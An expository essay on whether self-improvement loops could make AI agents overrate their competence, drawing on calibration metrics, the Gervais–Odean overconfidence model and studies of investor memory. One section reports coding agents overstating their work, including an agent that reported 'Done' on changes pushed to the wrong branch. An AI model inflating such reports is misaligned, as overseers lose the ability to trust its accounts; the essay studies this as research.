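# Can Self-Improvement Loops Teach AI Agents to Overrate Their Own Competence?

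## What it means for an AI agent to overrate its competence

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as editing a file, running a test or opening a web page, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Developers often improve such agents with material the agents produce themselves, including answers, recorded attempts and grades that a model gave to its own work. This saves human labour, but an agent that learns mainly from its own successes, or from work it graded itself, might come to overrate its competence. Traders make a similar error in a 2001 economic model by Simon Gervais and Terrance Odean, in which a trader who takes too much credit for past gains comes to overrate his own ability.

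An agent overrates its competence when some measurable output, a probability or a decision, implies more success than the agent achieves. The term implies nothing about an inner life. Such an agent attempts tasks it should decline and hands in faulty work without a warning, and people who trust its confidence skip the checks that would have caught the fault.

### Agents and the loops that improve them

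*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a scaffold (the prompts, memory, tools and control code around the model). A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, with its observations, reasoning, actions and result. Under the survey's definition, an agent improves itself when an update uses a signal from the agent's own runs to make a lasting change to the parameters or scaffold. A conversation that merely grows longer does not qualify, since its contents usually vanish when the task ends. In a self-improvement loop, the model's own outputs, usually after some selection or scoring, become the material for its next round of training or its next attempt.

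Four kinds of loop bear on the question, and they differ in what becomes of a failed attempt.

In the simplest self-improvement loop, a model answers a set of questions and developers fine-tune it on all the answers, right or wrong, without marking any as successes. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the given text more probable. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran such a loop for five rounds on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, using a fixed pool of 3,000 factual questions, in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*.

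Training on filtered successes adds an external test. The model makes many attempts, and only those that pass enter the training set, so it does not learn from the failed ones. For code, the test is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program and compare its behaviour with what the task requires.

Reinforcement learning from outcome rewards uses failed attempts as well as successful ones. It rewards each attempt based only on whether the final result passed the check, then makes the actions in passing attempts more probable and those in failing attempts less probable. Agent-RLVR, a method for coding agents that Ren and colleagues describe, contrasts passing programs with failed ones in this way. Because the reward applies to the whole trajectory, a lucky guess in a passing attempt can get as much credit as a sound step.

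The remaining kind of loop has no external check. In some versions the model rewards itself, either by answering one question many times and counting the majority answer as correct, or by using its own certainty as the reward. Other versions leave the model's parameters unchanged and store past attempts in a memory. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) represent each stored attempt as a task, a response and a score. When a similar task arrives, the agent retrieves the attempt and uses it as a precedent. If no correct answer is available, the agent or a related model assigns the score, so a wrong answer with a good score can later guide the agent's response.

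### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that psychologists have called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one's performance was better than it was, as when a student believes he got five of ten quiz questions right but got only three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student believes she got the best score in a class where half the students beat her. Overprecision is being too certain of a belief, whether or not the belief is flattering. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a figure such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the right answer less than half the time.

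On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy derive this pattern without assuming that people are biased in their own favour. Suppose a quiz taker expected to score 5 and has only a rough sense of how the quiz went. Under Bayes's rule for revising beliefs, her best estimate lies between the two. If she actually scored 3 and gives her expectation and her rough sense equal weight, she will guess 4 on average, one point too high.

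Language models show the same pattern. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had eleven models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess would fall within a given number of years. At the narrowest margin, the models put the chance at 34.2% on average, but 9.6% of guesses fell within it. At the widest, they put it at 80.5%, and 92.0% did. So an agent that fails most of a hard benchmark will tend to overestimate itself even if nothing in its training favoured success, and overestimation on hard tasks is therefore weak evidence for the trader's error.

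The trader analogy is about overestimation, because his mistake concerns his own ability. Most data on agents reflect both overestimation and overprecision. If an agent assigns too high a probability to having solved a particular task, it has both overestimated its performance and been too certain of its belief, and a single number combines the two errors. Moore and Healy found the same confound in most human studies of overestimation. Asking an agent how many of a hundred tasks it expects to have solved, and separately asking for a margin of error, would distinguish the two.

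Overplacement is harder to test in a model. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) prompted models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and compared the overconfidence in those roles with the models' own. Because the same model plays every role, the comparison shows more about how it pictures other people than about how it ranks among them.

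### Where an agent's view of its competence shows

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can treat the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence. But models lean towards some letters whatever the question, so Sumit and colleagues first subtracted each letter's average score. Written reasoning causes a worse problem, which Michael and colleagues ran into when they tried to compare token probabilities with the probabilities the model stated. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, the letter C is almost certain to follow, so its probability reflects the previous sentence more than the merits of the answer. An agent's trajectory may run to dozens of tool calls and have no single letter whose probability researchers could use.

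Researchers can instead ask for a numerical estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines the target as the probability that an agent with a given underlying model will succeed at a task, given the information available when the estimate is made. That information may be the task description alone, part of a trajectory or the finished work. In the paper's headline case, an agent succeeded on 22% of tasks, but the predicted success rate was 77%. A second agent with the same underlying model made the prediction, so "self-assessment" in such studies often means rating the work of another agent that uses the same model. Stated estimates are also coarse. In the age-at-death test, the models without special reasoning training gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their answers.

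An agent's behavior also implies a judgment of its own competence, through which tasks it attempts or declines and when it reports that the work is done. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so a risk-neutral agent should accept a contract only if it thinks success is more likely than failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated, and their bad decisions came from stating probabilities that were too high.

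Reports of completion are harder to interpret, because an agent can falsely report success without having estimated that success was likely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims in agents' reports by type, and 235 of them (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", although the pull request it was meant to update tracked a different branch. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests, without testing it, that graders during training may score a report that admits gaps below one that claims completeness. An agent trained this way would have learned to claim completeness in its reports, but might still give a low probability of success if asked.

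An agent's stated confidence, output probabilities and behavior overlap only partly as signals of confidence. In the four models tested in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than confidence derived from output probabilities, but each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after controlling for the other. A self-improvement loop could therefore inflate output probabilities without changing behavior, and an experiment on one signal does not show how the loop affects the others.

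### Calibration and discrimination

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it succeeds: of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance, it completes 80%. The simplest measure of a departure is mean confidence minus success rate, and a positive difference is overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is finer. It groups predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute gap between confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions:

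ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |success rateₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence c and its outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Discrimination is a separate property, which is whether confidence is higher on tasks that succeed than on tasks that fail. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

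Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and complete five. Agent A estimates a 70% chance of success on every task. Agent B estimates 90% on the five it completes and 50% on the five it fails.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Overconfidence | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 |

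A supervisor with time to check five pieces of work would catch all of Agent B's failures by checking the five with the lowest numbers. Agent A's numbers would not help the supervisor find its failures. Yet Agent A has the better ECE, because its numbers are 0.2 too high everywhere, while Agent B's are 0.1 too low on its successes and 0.5 too high on its failures. Subtracting 0.2 from every number would bring Agent A's ECE to zero, even though it would only be repeating its average success rate, a loophole that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. The same subtraction would not change AUROC, which therefore cannot detect uniform overconfidence.

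The Brier score reflects both faults. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) presents Murphy's 1973 decomposition, in which the score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term that depends only on the success rate. The score is 0.04 − 0 + 0.25 for Agent A and 0.13 − 0.25 + 0.25 for Agent B.

The distinction matters for training loops because the faults need different fixes. Sumit and colleagues call a model's overall level of confidence its temperature, after the number used to divide the model's raw scores, which softens or sharpens all its probabilities together. This rescaling can lower confidence that is too high overall, but it generally cannot separate wrong answers from right ones.

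### The argument in four premises

Someone who suspects agents of the trader's error might mean that agents are overconfident, that a training loop made them so, or that the loop did it by giving success too much credit. These are separate claims. Training on unfiltered answers involves no record of success, so any overconfidence that it produces must have another source. For the analogy to hold in full, four premises have to be true:

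1. A learner who over-credits success becomes overconfident.
2. Some self-improvement loops over-credit success.
3. The skew reaches the agent's estimate of itself and not only its skill.
4. Later feedback does not undo it.

Premise 1 comes from finance and psychology. *Overconfident Investors, Predictable Returns, and Excessive Trading* (Daniel and Hirshleifer, 2016) describes self-attribution bias as the habit of crediting successes to one's talents and blaming failures on bad luck, so that success raises confidence more than failure lowers it. In the finance model, a trader is overconfident if he rates his ability higher than an unbiased observer would after seeing the same record. A derivation from plausible assumptions would support the premise, as would evidence that people's confidence rises more after a win than it falls after an equally informative loss. Evidence that confidence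 changes by the right amount in both directions would count against it, as would evidence that people were already overconfident before their first win.

Premise 2 also needs a standard for over-crediting, since learning from success is much of what training is for. A loop over-credits success if its data or scores imply more ability than the complete record does. When a filter keeps 20 passes and discards 80 failures, the training set shows a 100% success rate for an agent that succeeded 20% of the time. For self-judged memories, Asadolahi and colleagues define bias as the grade minus the true value, and check whether the average bias is positive in episodes the agent got wrong. A positive average is weak evidence on its own, because if a wrong answer is worth 0 and no grade can fall below 0, any grader that sometimes misgrades a wrong answer will produce one. An average grade above the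 success rate across all episodes, right and wrong, would be better evidence. A loop in which failures lowered the score as much as successes raised it would count against the premise.

Agents and traders differ most on premise 3. A trader's record changes his opinion of himself but not his ability, whereas training on successes can also improve the agent, which would justify more confidence. A fair experiment therefore measures confidence and success on the same tasks before and after the loop, and runs a second loop without the skew for comparison. The results would support the premise if confidence outgrew success only in the skewed loop, but not if the two grew equally or if confidence outgrew success by the same amount in both loops. High initial confidence can distort the results. The model that Sumit and colleagues trained began with a mean confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%,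 which left little room for confidence to rise and made any drop look like progress. They corrected the confidence level first and measured drift from there. Using harder tasks after training would also distort the results, because difficulty alone raises overestimation.

Premise 4 concerns whether an inflated estimate persists, since it does limited harm if a few visible failures correct it. The premise would be supported by an agent that kept its estimate despite its failures, or by a loop that hid them, for instance by storing wrong answers with good grades. Barkan and colleagues found partial support. After a series of contracts in which the models could see their failures, several had lowered their estimates, but all still predicted success more often than the true rate of one half. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) provides evidence against the premise. On WebShop,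 a simulated online shop, training with a reward for ranking successes above failures raised AUROC from 0.518 to 0.728 and cut ECE from 0.452 to 0.185. However, researchers designed that reward to improve such predictions, and the harder test of premise 4 is whether the ordinary feedback agents receive in work and training has the same effect.

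## How over-crediting success makes a trader overconfident

Gervais and Odean (2001), in *Learning to be Overconfident*, derive premise 1 from a model of a trader who does not know his own ability and is not overconfident at the start. He infers his ability from his successes and failures. If he gives himself too much credit for the successes, he becomes overconfident for a time, and if this bias is large enough, he stays overconfident permanently.

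### The trader and his record

In each period the trader receives a private signal about a share's upcoming dividend. The signal equals the dividend with a probability equal to his ability. Otherwise it is noise, and he cannot tell the difference when he trades. His ability is either high (H) or low (L) and never changes. Before his first trade he believes, as an outside observer would, that his ability is H with probability φ₀. When the dividend becomes public, he compares it with his signal and learns for certain whether the signal was right. After t periods he has s successes and t − s failures.

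A rational trader applies Bayes's rule to this record. His probability of having high ability is

p = φ₀Hˢ(1−H)ᵗ⁻ˢ / [φ₀Hˢ(1−H)ᵗ⁻ˢ + (1−φ₀)Lˢ(1−L)ᵗ⁻ˢ]

and his expected ability, which is also his chance of being right next time, is R = pH + (1−p)L.

The biased trader uses the same rule with one change. Whenever he counts a success as evidence of high ability, he multiplies its weight by a number γ greater than 1:

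q = φ₀(γH)ˢ(1−H)ᵗ⁻ˢ / [φ₀(γH)ˢ(1−H)ᵗ⁻ˢ + (1−φ₀)Lˢ(1−L)ᵗ⁻ˢ]

The trader's expected ability is B = qH + (1−q)L. His overconfidence is the ratio of this estimate to the rational one, K = B/R. When γ = 1, the trader is rational and K = 1. Because γ can only raise his estimate, K is never below 1. A trader who has had no successes has nothing to over-credit, so he estimates his ability accurately.

The rule is easier to follow in odds. Each success multiplies the rational trader's odds of having high ability by H/L, and each failure multiplies them by (1−H)/(1−L). The biased trader uses the same factor for a failure but γH/L for a success, so he errs only when he updates on successes.

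### Ten periods of trading

Suppose an able trader is right nine times in ten (H = 0.9), a poor one is right half the time (L = 0.5), and a newcomer is equally likely to be either (φ₀ = 0.5). Let γ = 2 for the biased trader. Before the first trade, both the rational and the biased trader expect their ability to be 0.7.

Suppose the first signal is right. The rational trader's odds of high ability rise from 1 to 1.8, which makes his expected ability 0.757. The biased trader's odds rise to 3.6 and his expected ability to 0.813, so K is 1.07. If the second signal is wrong, both multiply their odds by 0.2, which leaves the rational trader at 0.36 and the biased one at 0.72. Both now think low ability is more likely, because able traders seldom fail and a failure therefore outweighs even a doubled success. The biased trader's confidence falls after the failure but remains higher than it should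 be.

Ten periods give the bias more room. The last column is the trader's expected profit in the next period.

| Successes in ten | Rational estimate R | Biased estimate B | Overconfidence K | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 1.01 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.565 | 1.12 | 0.249 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.811 | 1.56 | 0.216 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.894 | 1.42 | 0.287 |
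| 8 | 0.826 | 0.900 | 1.09 | 0.411 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.449 |

Overconfidence peaks when the trader has been right six times out of ten. A trader who has been right all ten times almost certainly has high ability, and over-crediting cannot raise his estimate above 0.9. With four successes, the evidence against high ability is so strong that doubling the odds for each success hardly changes his estimate. With six, the rational odds are about 18 to 1 against high ability, but the biased trader multiplies the odds in favour by 2⁶, or 64, and arrives at about 3.5 to 1 in favour.

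With these numbers, a rational trader needs to be right more than 73% of the time before he concludes that he is probably able, while the biased trader needs only 56%. If the biased trader's success rate stays between the two figures, he will believe he is able when a rational trader with the same record would conclude that he is probably not.

### What overconfidence costs

The profits come from a small market with two other participants. Liquidity traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the dividend, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total of all orders. The trader expects the dividend to be B times his signal y, and each share he buys raises the price by some amount λ, so the order that looks best to him is By/(2λ). The market maker knows the trader's record and his bias. He sets λ so that the price equals the dividend a rational observer would expect from the total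 order. With the variances of the dividend and of the liquidity traders' orders both set to 1, solving the two conditions together gives

order = y × √(B/(2R − B))

expected profit = ½ × √(B(2R − B))

A rational trader, for whom B equals R, orders y and expects to earn R/2. The trader with six successes orders 1.88 times as much. He expects large gains from a signal that is right about half the time, and his large orders move the price against him. He earns 0.216 on average, while a rational trader with the same record would earn 0.260. He also earns less than the trader with no successes, who earns 0.25. That trader is almost certainly unskilled, but he knows it.

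The most overconfident traders need not be the poorest, though. In the first period, a right signal earns 0.65 on average and a wrong one loses 0.35. The trader with no successes has therefore lost money ten times, while the one with six has mostly made money. Overconfidence lowers a trader's future earnings, but he becomes overconfident only after successes that have made him money. An observer who compared wealth with confidence might easily conclude that confidence makes traders rich.

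### When experience corrects the trader

Averaged over able and poor traders, K rises early in a career and then declines. In the example it is 1.05 after one period, about 1.13 after ten, 1.09 after fifty and 1.05 after a hundred. A trader starts with no successes to misread. In the early periods, successes accumulate before there is enough evidence to show whether the trader is able. Later there is so much evidence that even a biased reading of it is usually right.

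Poor traders account for most of this overconfidence. After ten periods, their K averages 1.20, compared with 1.05 for able traders. After a hundred periods, it is still 1.10, while the able traders' K has fallen to almost exactly 1. An able trader who over-credits his successes correctly comes to believe that he is able, but sooner than his record warrants.

A poor trader corrects himself only if his failures outweigh his inflated successes. In the long run he is right a fraction L of the time, so in an average period the logarithm of his odds changes by

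L × ln(γH/L) + (1−L) × ln((1−H)/(1−L))

If this is negative, the odds shrink towards zero and he learns the truth. The change is zero at

γ* = (L/H) × ((1−L)/(1−H))^((1−L)/L)

which is 2.78 in the example. A trader with γ = 2 is below the threshold but learns slowly: his odds of high ability shrink by about 15% in a typical period, where a rational trader's shrink by 40%. A trader with γ = 3 is above it. He needs to be right only 49% of the time to confirm his high opinion of himself, and a poor trader is right 50% of the time. More experience then makes him more certain of something false. In the end he trades three times as heavily as he should and earns 0.15 a period instead of 0.25, without ever finding out.

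Frequent feedback helps because how much a trader learns depends on how many results he has seen. A trader who gets a result every trading day sees a hundred in about five months. One who gets a result each quarter needs 25 years to see that many, and may spend most of his career near his peak overconfidence.

A small extension of the model shows that clear feedback matters even more. Suppose one result in four is reported wrongly, with a success shown as a failure or the reverse, and the trader knows this and allows for it. An able trader now appears to succeed 70% of the time and a poor one still 50%. The threshold γ* drops from 2.78 to 1.19. The trader with γ = 2, whom clear results would eventually have corrected, now never learns the truth, because each apparent failure is weaker evidence against him while he still doubles the weight of each apparent success. The same happens if able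 and poor traders actually differ little in skill. With H = 0.6 and L = 0.5, over-crediting each success by about 4% is enough to make the error permanent.

A bias of the same size may fade in one setting and persist in another, so for self-improvement loops the quality of the check matters at least as much as any tendency to over-credit success.

### Confirming news and contrary news

A second finance model from the same years instead places the bias in how an investor judges his private information. *Investor Psychology and Security Market Under- and Overreactions* (Daniel, Hirshleifer and Subrahmanyam, 1998) describes an investor who forms a private view of what a share is worth and then sees public news. He is overconfident if he thinks the errors in his private information are smaller than they are. Moore and Healy's term for this is overprecision, although the paper's motivation is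 the familiar one that people overrate their own skill.

News confirms the investor's view if it pushes the average of all public signals towards that view. In the simulated version of the model, he multiplies the precision he ascribes to his own information by 1.75 after confirming news and by 0.9 after any other news. It takes six pieces of contrary news to undo one piece of confirming news, so an even mixture of the two raises his confidence. This does not happen to the Gervais–Odean trader in the example above. In a simpler version the news is almost pure noise, yet his confidence still rises whenever the noise happens to match his view.

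Suppose a share is worth nothing, but an investor's private signal puts its value at 1. At first he judges the precision of his signal correctly, and the price goes to 0.5, which is a rational assessment. Without the bias, the price would fall from there as public news came in. With the bias, the average price keeps rising until it reaches 0.7366 in the sixteenth period, then begins a long decline to zero. His average confidence also rises and then falls.

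The decline has two causes. First, the average of the public signals becomes more precise as they accumulate, so he gives it more weight in his valuation. Second, news can confirm his view only while that view lies within two standard deviations of the public average. In this example, that range has typically become too narrow to include his view after about thirty signals, and every later piece of news reduces his confidence.

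In both models, asymmetric credit produces overconfidence that first grows and then fades. The Gervais–Odean trader reads too much into real successes, whereas the investor in Daniel and colleagues' model can also gain confidence from news that happens to support his view when he is wrong. Daniel and colleagues also cite a finding from psychology that people are more overconfident when feedback is slow or inconclusive, which fits both models.

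Both pairs of numbers are assumed rather than derived from a deeper theory of the mind. Looking back on the 1998 model, Daniel and Hirshleifer call its updating rule "admittedly ad hoc", though roughly consistent with the psychological evidence, and γ is the same sort of assumption. The models prove that biased credit is enough to produce overconfidence, but whether people actually assign credit this way is an empirical question.

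### Overconfidence without biased credit

A learner can also look like the biased trader while applying Bayes's rule correctly. In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) let success depend on a person's fixed ability and the quality of his surroundings, both unknown to him. Someone who starts out overrating his ability will then treat a success as more informative about it, and a failure as less informative, than someone with a more modest starting belief would. A student who is sure of his talent and keeps failing exams may decide that the exams are unfair, which is a correct inference given what he believed at the start.

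In this account, overconfidence causes the self-serving attributions, not the reverse. So if a learner credits itself for successes and blames circumstances for failures, that alone does not show that γ exceeds 1, because an inflated starting belief would produce the same pattern. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to know what the learner believed before the first result.

The two accounts also differ on whether experience teaches people their true ability. In the Gervais–Odean market, a rational trader with an inflated prior would eventually learn the truth, because his record depends only on his ability. In the setting that Hestermann and Le Yaouanq study, even endless results from one stable environment may not be enough to learn it, since high ability in poor surroundings can produce the same success rate as low ability in good ones. Moving between environments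 distinguishes the two cases. Overconfident people tend to move, because they are dissatisfied and expect better elsewhere, and after enough moves they can no longer blame their surroundings. Underconfident people do better than they expect, credit the environment, stay, and may never find out how good they are.

Experience can even do harm. *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) describes someone who overestimates his ability, never doubts that estimate, and learns only about an outside factor, such as his teammates' talent. The team does worse than he expected, so he concludes that the others are weak and takes over more of the work. That lowers output further, and he concludes that they are even weaker than he thought.

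In a simple version, suppose he overrates himself by one unit, and each unit of error in his view of the others leads to decisions that reduce output by 0.8 units. The first disappointment lowers his opinion of them by one unit, the resulting bad decisions lower it by another 0.8, the next by 0.64, and so on, until he underrates them by five units. By then, his one-unit error about himself has led to decisions that reduce output by four units. The more a wrong decision reduces output, the further he ends up from the right one. In a variant by Heidhues and colleagues, he is unsure of his ability and observes his own contribution with a favourable slant. The slanted observations make him overconfident, and he ends up with the same false opinion of his teammates.

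### Which assumptions a trained agent breaks

The Gervais–Odean result depends on three conditions: the trader has an explicit belief about his ability, he sees the outcome of every trade, and his ability stays the same however he interprets his record. Some agents meet the first two conditions, but training makes an agent's ability depend on how its record is interpreted.

The trader's belief is a number that changes with his results and determines the size of his orders. A language model may have no such number. Training changes how it acts without referring to any estimate of ability. If the agent's estimate does change, it does so as a side effect, and there is no reason to expect the change to follow Bayes's rule modified by γ. An agent that reads its past results in its prompt is much closer to the trader, since it can state a probability after each one. Barkan and colleagues came near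 the trader's situation by offering each model nine coding contracts in a row with no training in between, but a model that declined a contract did not learn how it would have done.

The market pays the trader a dividend that doesn't depend on what he thinks of his signal. Unit tests give a coding agent a similar independent check, although a weak set of tests is like the market in which one result in four is wrong. An agent that grades itself has no such check. And if a filter discards failed attempts before training, the agent isn't trained on the kind of failures that slowly correct the trader's overconfidence.

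The assumption of fixed ability matters most, because K measures overconfidence against the agent's record, and training on that record changes the model that produced it. Suppose an agent that succeeds half the time completes six tasks out of ten, over-credits those successes as the trader does, and estimates its success rate at 0.811. By the trader's standard, it is badly overconfident. But if training on those six successes raised its true success rate to 0.8, the estimate would be almost exactly right, for reasons unrelated to how the agent reached it.

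Training can also reduce a model's ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had six open models attempt each of a set of maths and science questions five times, and labelled each question according to whether the model could solve it. They then trained each model to predict its own labels before answering. When they fine-tuned the models on the bare labels, the models kept on average only 33.7% of their original performance in maths and 19.9% in science. The labels described what each model could do before training, and one model, Qwen3-4B, fitted the old science labels more and more closely while its ability to solve the questions declined. A model can therefore come to claim that it can solve questions it no longer can, even though no one has over-credited a success, because its estimate still reflects its earlier ability.

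Reinforcement learning on the same labels largely avoided the problem. It rewarded a model for decisions that matched the label and penalised it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Average performance afterwards was 100.8% of the original in maths and 102.0% in science. The researchers also retested every model after training and scored its decisions against the new results, and in most cases the decisions matched the model's current abilities better than before. For a trained agent, the equivalent of R, the rational estimate, has to be calculated from new attempts like these because the old record is out of date.

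## Do people learn overconfidence from their own successes?

The trader in Gervais and Odean's model becomes overconfident because, by assumption, he gives extra weight to each success. People often do grow more confident after successes, but much of the evidence has other explanations, and participants in the strongest recent experiments became overconfident without giving success any extra weight.

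People can make the trader's error without over-weighting their successes. They might weigh successes and failures equally but forget more of the failures. Or they might remember everything but count only some results, in a way that favours successes. For example, a person might count only the shares he has sold, when he tends to sell the ones that have gained.

Suppose an investor bought twenty shares, of which ten rose and ten fell. He judges his skill by the proportion of winners, and the correct figure is 50%. If he counts every winner twice, he gets 67%. If he forgets 30% of the winners and 40% of the losers, he remembers seven winners and six losers, and gets 54%. If he has sold eight winners and two losers and counts only those sales, he gets 80%.

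### Judging skill by the shares one sold

Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, a tendency economists call the disposition effect. *Disposed to Be Overconfident* (Gödker, Odean and Smeets, 2026) argues that this increases overconfidence, because people judge their skill by the gains and losses they have realised and ignore those on shares they still hold.

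They first looked for the effect among customers of a Dutch bank. In July 2020 they asked customers what percentage of the bank's retail investors had earned a higher return than them in 2019, and they matched 1,479 answers to trading records. Among customers with the same actual rank, customers ranked themselves 0.36 percentage points higher for each additional realised gain, net of losses. For the 415 customers who reported their own sales from memory, the figure was 0.63 points.

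Both effects are small, and the customers overrated themselves by only one percentile point on average, placing themselves at 55.7 when their true average was 54.7. The link also may not be causal, since people who want to think well of themselves might both sell their winners and rank themselves highly.

To rule that out, the researchers let a computer decide what to sell. In the first experiment, 301 Americans picked five shares from a list of twenty. Five of the twenty were good shares, with a 60% chance of rising in each period, and the rest were ordinary, with a 40% chance. Participants were not told which shares were good, but they saw each share's last three price changes. After each of the first four periods, the computer sold one of their shares and they chose a replacement. For one group it sold a random winner whenever there was one, and for the other a random loser. Everyone also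 saw the gains and losses on the shares they still held.

Each participant played twice, for eight sales in all. The first group made a profit on an average of 7.7 sales, and the second on 1.0. The groups had almost identical total earnings, and both picked about 5.8 good shares out of 18. The researchers then asked participants how likely they were to finish in the top half of a group of ten if they played another round. The group that had sold winners put the chance at 59.3%, and the group that had sold losers put it at 47.4%. Total portfolio performance had no significant relation to the answers.

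Participants might have inferred something from the computer's choice of what to sell, so 305 new participants in a third experiment were told the rule. Their answers were 61.3% and 42.9%, so the gap did not shrink. These people knew the computer was picking winners or losers on purpose and still treated the results as evidence about their skill. Across all three experiments, with 1,208 participants, the gap was 16 points.

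The effect ran in both directions. In the pooled data, people who had sold losing investments put their chances at 44.7%, which is underconfident. So they seem to have taken realised losses as seriously as realised gains. Gödker and colleagues stress that their account needs a bias only in which results people count, not in how they update on a result.

Both groups overestimated how many good shares they had picked. The group that had sold winners guessed 7.8 and the group that had sold losers guessed 6.9, so some of the overestimation was unrelated to sales. Picking good shares was hard, and Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tasks.

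In the second experiment, 602 participants then chose how many of six risky shares to invest in. Three was the best number for someone indifferent to risk. About 55% of those who had sold winners bought more than three, compared with 42% of those who had sold losers. The 13-point difference fell to 9 points after the researchers controlled for earlier investments and other factors. Changed beliefs about skill may not fully explain the difference, because earlier research they cite found that people avoid risk after realising a loss, whatever they think of their skill. Avoiding risk does not explain the participants' stated chances of finishing in the top half, although they earned nothing for estimating those chances accurately.

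### Remembering the winners

Walters and Fernbach (2021), in *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, asked 411 American investors to recall their returns on the two investments that had affected their portfolios most in 2019, and then to look them up. On the most important investment, investors remembered an average return of 44.1%, but their financial statements showed 39.8%. On the second, they remembered 40.6% and the statements showed 33.5%. Investors whose recalled returns exceeded their actual returns by more also expected to beat the market by more over the following year.

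A second study, with 144 investors and up to ten trades each, separated two kinds of memory error. For the trades they recalled, investors remembered an average return of 30.6%, when the actual average was 27.0%. They also forgot 39.7% of their losing trades but only 29.9% of their winning ones. The two errors were almost unrelated across investors, and each independently predicted overconfidence. Because investors forgot many winners too, forgetting only slightly distorted their record, with losing trades making up 23.6% of the trades on their statements and 19.3% of those they recalled.

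These correlations could arise because people who like to boast both exaggerate their past returns and predict high future ones. A third study therefore had half of its 366 investors look up their returns on two important investments, while the others looked up the sectors in which they had invested. Those who had looked up their returns expected to beat the market by 5.8 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for the others. In a follow-up study where each trade would cost a dollar, they also asked for fewer trades a month, 13.2 compared with 16.4.

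Looking up the record removed a little over a third of the overconfidence, so something other than faulty memory must account for the rest. Walters and Fernbach concede that seeing disappointing returns may have caused this reduction by lowering investors' opinions of themselves, not by correcting their memories.

*Investor Memory* (2021) reports an experiment that bears on whether the error is self-serving. People over-remembered good outcomes and under-remembered bad ones for investments they had chosen. People who had only watched the outcomes, or had not chosen the investments, showed no such bias. The bias therefore depends on choosing, and a general tendency to remember good news cannot explain it.

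In an earlier version of their paper, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2025) reported that the Dutch bank's customers also recalled more realised gains than their records showed, but did not significantly misremember losses. The records may exaggerate how much customers misremembered gains, because a sale counted as a gain or loss only if the investor had bought the share since January 2013, and many shares bought earlier had probably risen by 2019.

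### Success followed by overreach

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer overconfidence from decisions. In *Does Past Success Lead Analysts to Become Overconfident?* (2006), Hilary and Menzly found that analysts who had predicted company earnings better than the median analyst over the previous four quarters tended to make next forecasts that were less accurate and further from the consensus. Hilary and Charles Hsu later found a similar pattern in 5,768 forecasts that managers made about their own firms between 1994 and 2007. According to HKUST's *Overconfidence can put halt winning streaks* (2012), Hilary and Hsu think this happens because managers mistake their luck for skill, then rely too much on private information and too little on market prices and analysts' forecasts.

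Accuracy can fall after a good run simply because luck rarely lasts. The move away from the consensus is better evidence of overconfidence, since fading luck would not cause it, but a good reputation might. A mistake does less harm to an analyst with a strong record, and a bold forecast that proves right may win more attention than a safe one. Such an analyst could take more risks while knowing exactly how good he is.

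*The Dynamics of Overconfidence* (Deaves, Lüders and Schröder, 2005) measured confidence more directly. Every month, about 350 German finance professionals gave a range they were 90% sure would contain Germany's main share index, the DAX, six months later. The researchers converted these into one-month ranges so they could check them sooner. In the best months about 80% of the ranges contained the index, and in many months fewer than half did.

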